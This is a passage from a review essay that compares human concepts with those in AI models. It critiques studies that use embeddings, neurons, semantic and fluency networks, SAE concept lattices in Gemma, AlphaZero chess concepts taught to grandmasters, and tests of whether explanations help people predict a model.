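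A grouping has an advantage when it is scored in the space it came from. The result reported by Shani and colleagues may therefore mean only that people's categories don't match the layout of a model's embeddings, which the moderate agreement of 0.55 had already shown. A fairer test would also score the categories in a space built from human similarity judgments, or score one model's clusters in another model's space. If those clusters also scored worse than the second model's own, the inefficiency would not be specific to human categories.

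The two terms are also in different units. Doubling every number in the embeddings would quadruple the second term and leave the first unchanged, although the model would represent the same relations. The researchers found no reliable link between this score and results on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, so their findings don't show that efficient clusters help or harm performance.

### Neurons instead of embeddings

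The choice of measurement can greatly change the results of a comparison. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared concepts by the neurons that respond to them in three Pythia models. For each concept, they had another language model write sentences, then tested how well each neuron's activation separated 400 sentences about the concept from 1,000 about other concepts. A neuron that did this well enough for cats, for example, counted as an "expert" on cats.

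The similarity of "cat" and "dog", for example, was the Jaccard similarity of their two sets of experts. The method compares whole sets, so it works even if no neuron has a single meaning. Across 1,000 pairs of words, the correlation with people's similarity judgments was 0.70 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 0.77 and 0.79 for models with 1 billion and 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. For word embeddings from the same models, the correlation was never above 0.25.

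The neurons had 400 sentences of context for each concept, while the embedding came from a single word on its own, in the model's last layer. The gap between 0.79 and 0.25 therefore doesn't show that neurons are better than embeddings in general. Averaging the activations for "cat" over the same 400 sentences would make the comparison fairer and could close much of the gap.

A map could also reflect the sentences more than the model, as with the biology textbook. Stories about cats and stories about dogs, for example, both mention pets and owners. Fedzechkina and colleagues found some evidence against this. When they repeated the test on copies of the models saved after a single training step, they found no reliable correlation with people's judgments, so the sentences alone were not enough to produce one.

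They also looked for hierarchies in ten subject areas. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal". This share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports, and the baselines were all below 15%. The same method could test typicality by checking whether "robin" shares more experts with "bird" than "penguin" does.

### The same concepts in three tasks

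In 2023, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* tested, with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, whether different tasks reveal the same map. The researchers used property lists from Belgian students who answered in Dutch. They also had Americans rate pairs of words from 1 to 7, and choose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. They made a map from each task and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances the other could account for. They then gave the tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3:

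| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Property lists and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Property lists and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human maps agreed well despite the differences in language, country and decade. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 might have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

GPT-3's two low figures in the table may only show that it was bad at using a seven-point scale, since both involve its ratings. Its lists and triplets matched each other as well as people's triplets and ratings did. The choice of concepts also contributed a lot to the high human figures, because people's maps mainly separated living things from tools and showed little detail within each group. Different people did each task, so the figures measure the consistency of group averages, not of any one person.

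GPT-3 left a lot out of its property lists. Its lists for the 30 concepts contained 580 different properties and 786 pairings of a concept with a property. When the researchers asked it whether each concept had each property, it answered yes 7,845 times. The map built from these answers matched people's maps well, but the map built from the original lists did not.

The researchers also tested a few other models. Asking some of the models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to people's, but only some of those models became more consistent across tasks. The test takes about 21,000 short questions, so repeating it on a current model would cost very little.

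### Associations, definitions and category links

Consistency is a virtue only when the tasks ask for the same thing. "Doctor" should have different neighbours in a network of associations than in a network of category relations. Abramski and colleagues looked for this difference in their three layers for Mistral and Llama 3, and in three comparable layers for people:

| Layer | | People | Mistral | Llama 3 |
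|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free associations | Words | 24,308 | 20,339 | 38,987 |
| | Links | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 |
| | Density | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Definitions | Words | 16,200 | 16,806 | 18,526 |
| | Links | 83,971 | 153,771 | 214,172 |
| | Density | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Category relations | Words | 34,211 | 26,451 | 27,676 |
| | Links | 94,541 | 236,931 | 110,430 |
| | Density | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

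Density is the share of possible links that are present. It falls as a network grows, so it can mislead when networks differ in size. Llama 3's association layer is less dense than people's, but its words have slightly more links on average (28, compared with 26).

The researchers then tested whether any layers were redundant. Their program merged the two layers whose combination lost the least information about the pattern of links, then checked whether the result described that pattern more economically than three separate layers. For people, the best description kept all three layers separate. For both models, it merged associations with category relations and kept definitions separate.

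Abramski and colleagues found a likely reason in the models' answers. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models tended to give an association such as "table" instead of leaving the answer blank. Mistral's category layer has two and a half times as many links as the human one, which fits this explanation. But Llama 3's layer also merged, and it has only slightly more links, so the number of links can't be the whole reason.

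A serious problem with this comparison is that its human data came from two different groups. Thousands of volunteers supplied the associations, but the definitions and category relations came from WordNet, which specialists compiled. The two groups did very different jobs, so their networks might well differ even if ordinary people mix up associations and categories as the models do. Testing this would require asking ordinary people for the opposite of "chair" and counting how many answer "table".

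The same problem affects the researchers' findings on gender stereotypes. They activated words such as "woman" and "man" in each network, let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much of it reached 172 words such as "nurse" and "engineer". In the human networks, stereotypes were strongest in the associations and weaker in the definitions and category relations. The models showed no consistent pattern. The human result could mean that deliberate knowledge limits stereotypes, as Abramski and colleagues suggest, or that dictionary writers avoid them.

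### Words about personality and morality

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) avoided the problem with WordNet's relations by comparing only free associations. They chose cue words from lists for the Big Five personality traits, a theory of stereotypes, and a theory of the foundations of morality. The models were Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their data came from the same two collections of human and model associations that Abramski and colleagues used, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence.

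Fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human network and a given model's network. The models' groups of closely linked words matched people's groups better than chance, with Mistral usually the closest. Both the models' and people's groups matched the categories of the psychological theories only modestly, so a model whose word groups don't follow the Big Five traits isn't necessarily less like people.

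Zhang and Ma also tested whether the networks held information about meaning that the people and models had not been asked to give. They used people's ratings of the words with the most similar associations to predict how pleasant, exciting, controllable or concrete people find a given word. All the models' associations held some of this information, but human associations gave the best predictions for all four qualities. Among the models, Mistral was usually the best on the first three, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on concreteness.

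The two studies seem to disagree on vocabulary. Zhang and Ma found that people gave the widest range of words on all three lists, but in the table above, Llama 3 has far more words than people. This may be partly because the full set of cues is much larger than the three lists. Abramski and colleagues also filtered out replies that occurred only once, which may also contribute because it removes the most replies from whichever group gives the most unusual ones.

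### Fluency networks and their contradictions

Researchers can also build a word network from a fluency task, in which people list as many words of one kind as they can in a minute. Two words are linked if the same participants tend to name both. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used lists of words beginning with F from 106 people. They prompted 34 models to play each person in turn, giving the model that person's age, education and number of correct words.

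The weight of a link is the cosine between two words' patterns across participants, which for lists like these is

$$w_{AB}=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A n_B}}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of participants who named each word, and $n_{AB}$ is the number who named both. In the human lists, 30 people named "fire" and 28 named "fan". If 15 people had named both, the weight would be 0.52. The researchers then applied a filter called TMFG, which keeps strong links and always leaves 3*n* − 6 of them for *n* words.

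One study built networks for people and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the most human-like lists, from the 197 words that both had produced. The clustering coefficient was 0.42 for people and 0.37 for Claude, and the average path between words was 5.32 steps for people and 4.40 for Claude. People's words formed tighter groups that were further apart. The link weights in the two networks had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

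Earlier work had found the opposite for paths. Both Qiu and colleagues and Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which people and models named animals. The models' networks had lower clustering but longer paths than people's. Domanti and colleagues then compared 81 psychology students with 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. They asked for animals, for fruit and vegetables, and for words associated with "building" and "notebook", and again found longer paths in the model:

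| Study | Task | Model | Model's clustering | Model's paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Animals | Several | Lower | Longer |
| Domanti and colleagues | Two categories and two association cues | ChatGPT-4o | Slightly lower (0.705 against 0.710–0.715) | Longer (4.38 against 3.33–3.43) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Words beginning with F | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lower (0.37 against 0.42) | Shorter (4.40 against 5.32) |
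| Zhang and Ma | Free association | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Higher | Longer |

The human ranges from the study by Domanti and colleagues are for the more creative and less creative halves of the students. Zhang and Ma divided each measure by its value in comparable random networks.

Network size can't explain why Qiu's and Domanti's teams reached conflicting results on paths, because both gave the human and model networks the same numbers of words and links. The rule for drawing links can't explain the conflict alone either, since both teams used the cosine and the TMFG filter. That rule may explain why Zhang and Ma found higher clustering, because they linked each cue to its replies, regardless of which words one participant named together.

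That leaves the task as the most likely cause. Listing animals relies on meaning, and people tend to move through related groups such as pets and farm animals. Listing words that start with F makes them search by spelling and sound, which they rarely do otherwise. But the studies also used different models, prompts and participants, so nobody can yet separate these causes. The people in the F study later did fluency tasks based on meaning, so a proper comparison would only require giving both kinds of task to the same models.

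The treatment of rare words could also matter. Domanti and colleagues kept only words that at least two participants in every group had named. Qiu and colleagues describe no such rule, and their totals imply that at least 44 of the 197 words each appeared in only one of Claude's 106 sessions. Two such words from the same session have a cosine of 1, the highest possible, even if they are unrelated.

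The differences in clustering deserve less attention than their tiny p-values suggest. Both teams compared 1,000 random halves of each network as if these were separate observations. Taking 10,000 halves would make the p-values even smaller without adding any data. In the study of ChatGPT-4o, clustering differed by a negligible 0.01 at most, but the difference in path length was about one step in four.

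### One person or a crowd?

All these networks treat a session with a model as if it were a participant. That makes sense only if sessions differ from one another as people do, and the F lists show that they don't. People and models gave nearly the same total number of words, about 1,790, but the models repeated themselves far more:

| | Different words | Words from only one participant or session |
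|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 62 | 8 |

Newer models didn't reliably give more varied words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's words were more varied than those of its successors. Claude models gave fewer different words when they reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.2 gave more as its reasoning effort increased.

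Qiu and colleagues also measured how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest, using the rule that the word at rank *r* has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. For people, α was 0.89, so the tenth most common word should appear about an eighth as often as the first. For the models, α ranged from 1.19 to 1.53, so the tenth word should appear between a fifteenth and a thirty-fourth as often as the first.

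Mixing models produced fewer different words than Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave by itself, because the models shared too much of their vocabulary. The researchers put together 1,000 artificial crowds, each with 106 participants drawn at random from different models. The crowds gave an average of 179 different words, and the best gave 214. When the researchers compared models in pairs, on average 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary were also in the larger one.

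The creativity study found a similarly narrow range in the originality of ideas. Domanti and colleagues asked for unusual uses for a shoe and a fork, and two judges rated the originality of each idea without knowing where it came from. The students' average scores ranged from 1.57 to 2.44, while those of the 81 chats ranged from 1.93 to 2.07, close to the human average.

This difference arises partly because a chat produced about 44 ideas and a student about 16, and an average over more ideas varies less. But even if all the variation among students were due to chance, having each student produce 44 ideas would reduce their standard deviation only from about 0.11 to 0.06, still twice that of the chats. The best ideas did vary between chats, with the average score for a chat's top three ranging from 2.0 to 3.5, compared with 2.0 to 4.0 for students.

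A model therefore matches a group's common answers and middling scores but misses the unusual ones, so it resembles the group's average more than its full range. Whether it resembles a single person is harder to judge, because these studies tested each person only once. Someone who listed words with F on 106 different days might also repeat the same few dozen words, and a model could be more varied than that person.

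A lack of variety is a problem for fluency networks because their links depend on differences between participants. If a model named "dog", "cat" and "elephant" in all 81 chats, every pair of these words would have a cosine of 1, and the network could not show that dogs and cats are more closely associated than dogs and elephants. The filter would still keep a fixed number of links, even though these would all be equally strong. Free association is safer for models that give nearly the same list every time, because each link comes from a direct reply to a cue.

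The usual remedy is to give a model a role to play, but the results so far are poor. The models in the F study were given each person's age and education, and Wang and colleagues had theirs play people in 30 different occupations. In other parts of their study, Zhang and Ma gave models detailed profiles of real people, including their answers to earlier surveys. The profiles improved predictions of those people's answers to a personality questionnaire, but the simulated answers still varied much less than the real ones.

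## When models and people do not share the same concepts

Scores that compare two maps concept by concept are based on a list of items that the researcher supplies. In an odd-one-out task, people and a model both receive "dog", "wolf" and "table", and the score depends on how each arranges them. The score can show that a model puts the wolf in an unusual place, but it can't reveal a concept that only the model has, because the researcher never listed it. Gromov-Wasserstein matching ignores the names, but it still tries to match every item, including those with no counterpart.

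One way around this is to compare how people and a model divide up the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues do this with SAE features. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so a model concept is the set of inputs on which one or more chosen features are all active. A model concept may have no human counterpart, and vice versa.

### A lattice of four animals

Suppose, as an invented example, that three features are active on these animals:

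| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | active | – | active |
| Bat | active | – | active |
| Penguin | active | active | – |
| Salmon | – | active | – |

To carry the human concept "bird" into the model, we list the features that are active on both the robin and the penguin, which gives only feature 1. To carry it back, we list every animal on which feature 1 is active, which gives the robin, the bat and the penguin. The result is a broader concept than "bird", perhaps "warm-blooded animal". "Flying animal" returns unchanged, because the robin and the bat are the only animals on which features 1 and 3 are both active.

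If $N_i$ is the set of inputs on which feature *i* is active, the two steps for a concept *C* and a set of features *M* are

$$f(C)=\{i : C\subseteq N_i\}\qquad g(M)=\bigcap_{i\in M}N_i$$

The round trip $g(f(C))$ contains every member of *C*, because every feature in $f(C)$ is active on all of them. So under this exact rule the result is always the same as *C* or broader, whatever the model has learned.

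The sets that return unchanged form a concept lattice, in which each set lies below the larger sets that contain it. The idea comes from formal concept analysis, an established branch of mathematics. For the four animals, the lattice is:

```
                  all four
                 /        \
robin, bat, penguin     penguin, salmon
        |          \     /
    robin, bat     penguin
             \     /
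              none
```

The penguin has two parents, which is impossible in a tree. It also has its own place because features 1 and 2 together pick it out, though neither does alone. No set contains the robin without the bat, so these features can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Carrying human concepts into Gemma and back

Zhang and colleagues tried the round trip on 36 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. They defined most of their human concepts by spelling, such as the tokens that start with "s" or with "st", so there is no dispute about which tokens belong. Adding 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, and various combinations brought the total to 1,628 concepts.

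In real data, hardly any feature is active on every token of a large concept, so the researchers relaxed the exact rule. They mapped each concept to the smallest feature active on at least 70% of its tokens, and mapped that node back to the smallest human concept containing at least 70% of the node's tokens. They used a single feature because, when several must be active together, the tokens that each one misses add up. Three features that are each active on 80% of a letter's tokens might all be active together on only 40%.

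Of the 1,628 concepts, 0.3% led back to themselves, 37.5% led back to a broader concept and none led back to a narrower one. The rest led to some other concept or had no return path.

The zero is less striking than it looks, because a narrower result is impossible under the exact rule and unlikely under the relaxed one. Under the relaxed rule, the node has to cover 70% of the original concept, and the returning concept has to contain 70% of the node. A narrower concept would therefore need to contain about half of the original (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and few prefixes make up half of their letter.

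Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about nested concepts, such as "st" inside "s". Under the exact rule, the larger concept's set must contain the smaller one's. But this guarantee was almost meaningless, because in 96% of nested pairs the larger concept had no node of its own and was placed at the top of the lattice, which contains everything. The 70% rule reduced that share to 30% but removed the guarantee. Only 0.8% of the pairs kept their order. In 39%, both concepts had the same node, and in 29% neither node lay inside the other.

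That last figure is better evidence of a real difference. For prefixes inside letters it was 27%, but it dropped to 1.4% when the researchers replaced each prefix with a random set of the same size from the same letter. The cause seems to be that the features respond to more than the first letter. A letter's node was generally closer to "this letter near the start" than to "starts with this letter". The node for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". A node typically held 97% of the tokens that start with its letter, but was 2.7 times as large as that set. A token that starts with "tw" therefore belongs under both "t" and "w". In one SAE the node for "w" was the smaller of the two, so "tw" ended up under "w".

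Someone building a map could easily miss this. A language model wrote a rule for the "b" node that scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The rule was too broad, and the held-out sample barely penalised that.

In absorption, a narrow feature takes over from a broader one that should contain it. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, but none lay inside the feature it took over from. In one case, the two features responded roughly to "s near the start" and "st anywhere in the token". These overlap on words like "stasis", but neither contains the other.

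Gemma may still have the human concept. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations identified the first letter of new tokens 95.8% of the time, so the activations contain this information even though the SAE has no separate feature for it. The test covers isolated tokens and mostly spelling, so its results may not carry over to concepts such as "bird". The results for the word lists were no better, however. Weekdays had their own features, but these were usually outside the node for "time".

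Starting from the features worked better. When one feature lay inside another that was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs tested were genuine cases of a narrower kind within a broader one, such as Reuters within news media. But most features lay only inside much broader ones, and only 3% of those pairs were genuine. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the two directions too closely, because a language model can describe almost any set of tokens, while a human concept can only be matched to features that exist.

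Some sets in the lattice had no obvious human label. The researchers examined 120 pairs of features that were active together far more often than chance, and a short rule described the overlap well for 37 of them. Seven of these were surprising. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting were both active on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". Six of the 120 overlaps had no describable pattern, so features that are often active together do not necessarily form a concept.

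### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

An unfamiliar set might be a discovery or a fault in the map. If people can learn the concept and then do something they couldn't do before, it is probably a discovery. Chess suits this test because programs play it better than any person.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They did not have to know in advance which concepts to look for. AlphaZero compares possible continuations when it chooses a move. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred one scored higher throughout. They favoured directions that involved few of the activations, and each direction was a candidate concept. *PNAS* published the journal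 version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They then tested whether each concept was novel and teachable. For novelty, they compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games with those on human games. A concept passed if the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those in human games. For teachability, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept. The concept passed if this student then chose the stronger program's moves more often in new positions. The teachability test removes directions that are only noise, but the student is a neural network of the same design, so a person might still be unable to learn a concept that passes.

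Four grandmasters took part in the human test. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reports that all four had won a world championship title (classical, blitz or women's). They first solved puzzles based on the concepts without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In the preprint, their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

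These gains rest on very few puzzles. A gain of six points is one more correct answer out of 16, and a gain of 42 points is five more out of 12. If a player had a 50% chance of solving each puzzle, their scores on two sets of 12 would typically differ by about 20 points through luck alone. The improvement in all four players is stronger evidence, because luck would produce it at most about once in 16 times.

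Even if the improvement is real, its cause is uncertain. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from a better general sense of the moves AlphaZero tends to choose. A second group could study AlphaZero's solutions to positions unrelated to the concepts. Only a larger gain in the first group would show that the players had learned the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues conclude that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level. The results make this plausible, but a sample of four players is too small to establish it.

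Other work suggests that strong chess networks may contain many such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". However, low accuracy for human concepts doesn't by itself show that new ones have replaced them. The main role of deep layers is to select a move, so the network may drop a human concept once it has used it.

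### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no names for the concepts they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, argue that people will need new words for such concepts. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they look alike. A familiar label hides the difference, as with the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People who see that label may assume that the neuron responds to everything they would call sentiment, and a new word would remind them to check.

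A possible example is the image classifier's neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata interprets the neuron as a detector of a single shape found in both. If he is right, the neuron has one meaning and seems to have two only because people have no word for the shape.

Hewitt and colleagues also want words that people can combine with others. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", but a paragraph of description is hard to combine in this way. To show how this might work, they added a new token to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. They trained only the numbers that represent that token, using pairs of better and worse responses, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

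Two of their three words taught the model a human concept:

- The word for length replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". The ordinary model never met the limits on the test prompts. With the new word, many more responses did.
- The word for diversity asked for varied responses. When the researchers had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found the number only about 20% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time after 10 guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

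The researchers trained the third word, by contrast, to stand for whatever Gemma rated highly among its own responses. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, although the training had never used the word with "not". On average, Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

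This result gives only modest support to the most important claim here. The word can be used to control the model's responses, but people still have to work out what it means by reading them, and the experiment did not test whether they could. They may also describe it in ordinary words, such as "effusive".

Hewitt and colleagues anticipate that objection. They accept that a description in existing words may always be possible, but think it will often be too long to use. The letter features offer some support for this, since none of the short descriptions Zhang and colleagues tried fitted them well. But those descriptions were limited to 20 words, so a slightly longer one might have been enough.

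Another objection is that models' concepts will converge on ours as models improve, so the problem will go away. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a program that plays better than any person must have learned something people don't know, so the gap is more likely to widen. This reply is convincing for chess and Go but weaker for everyday concepts, which models learn largely from what people write.

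They also reject the view that a complete map of a model's features and their functions would make new words unnecessary. They point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists still don't understand despite having mapped all its connections. That is a good argument against expecting too much of an exhaustive map, and it fits with the fact that people have to prune and group attribution graphs before they can read them. But whoever maps the model still has to find a concept before anyone can name it. A word for an SAE feature would also be of little use if the feature disappeared when someone retrained the dictionary, as more than half did in the test by Paulo and Belrose.

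Some researchers would rather avoid abstraction and describe a network's mechanism exactly. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this approach has no obvious stopping point, since one could go from circuits to single units, computer code and even atoms. They add that people may not be able to learn the parts found this way. Schut and colleagues had to filter separately for learnability, and even then they tested only world-class chess players.

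### Do maps help people predict a model?

The natural way to test whether a map gives people a correct mental model of an AI system is to check whether it helps them predict the system's answers, which researchers call simulatability. *ConSim* (2025) describes a typical experiment. People first learn about the task and see a general explanation of the model, then study examples with the model's answers. They then guess the model's answers to new examples. *ConSim* uses a language model in place of people, which makes it possible to compare many explanations, but an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

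Studies with people have produced conflicting results. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could change texts and watch how the model's predictions changed, and some also saw explanations of those predictions. Participants later predicted the model's answers to new texts only slightly better than by guessing, and those who had seen explanations did no better than those who had not. This was true even of a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word and which most researchers would consider easy to understand.

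*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that people predicted a model's output more accurately with explanations from either of two concept-based methods than with no explanation. With the paper's own method, they were correct 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles. With Concept-Shap, an older method, they were correct 83.3% and 78.3% of the time.

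The difference may arise because people in the 2025 study could see the explanation for each text while they predicted the model's answer to it. An explanation that lists concepts such as "pleasant smell" may reveal the answer. In the 2021 study, people saw explanations only while they were learning, and then had to rely on memory. This made the test much harder, but also a better test of whether they had formed a mental model.

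The amount of information also matters. The human study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared explanations of 32 concepts, its longest, with shorter lists and with a set of ten example images. Even a pruned attribution graph for a single prompt can be larger than that, and a map of a whole subject has thousands of nodes. A user would need a small part of the map, chosen for their question.

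None of these experiments gave people a map with links between concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people linked pairs, but asked only how related the two concepts were, not what CLIP would do. So the studies don't show whether links add anything to a list of concepts or a few good examples. Anyone who claims that a map improves understanding should test that claim directly.

Such a test needs at least four groups. One would see only examples of the model's answers, another the same examples with a list of concepts, a third the examples with the full map, and a fourth the examples with a map whose links the researchers had shuffled. Everyone would then predict the model's answers to new inputs without looking at the material. They could also try to change an input so that the model corrects a mistake, which requires knowing what the model responds to. Detecting a difference between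 60% accuracy in one group and 70% in another takes about 350 answers from each group, and more if each person gives many answers, because one person's answers are not independent. If people do as well with the shuffled map as with the real one, the real map's links did not help them.
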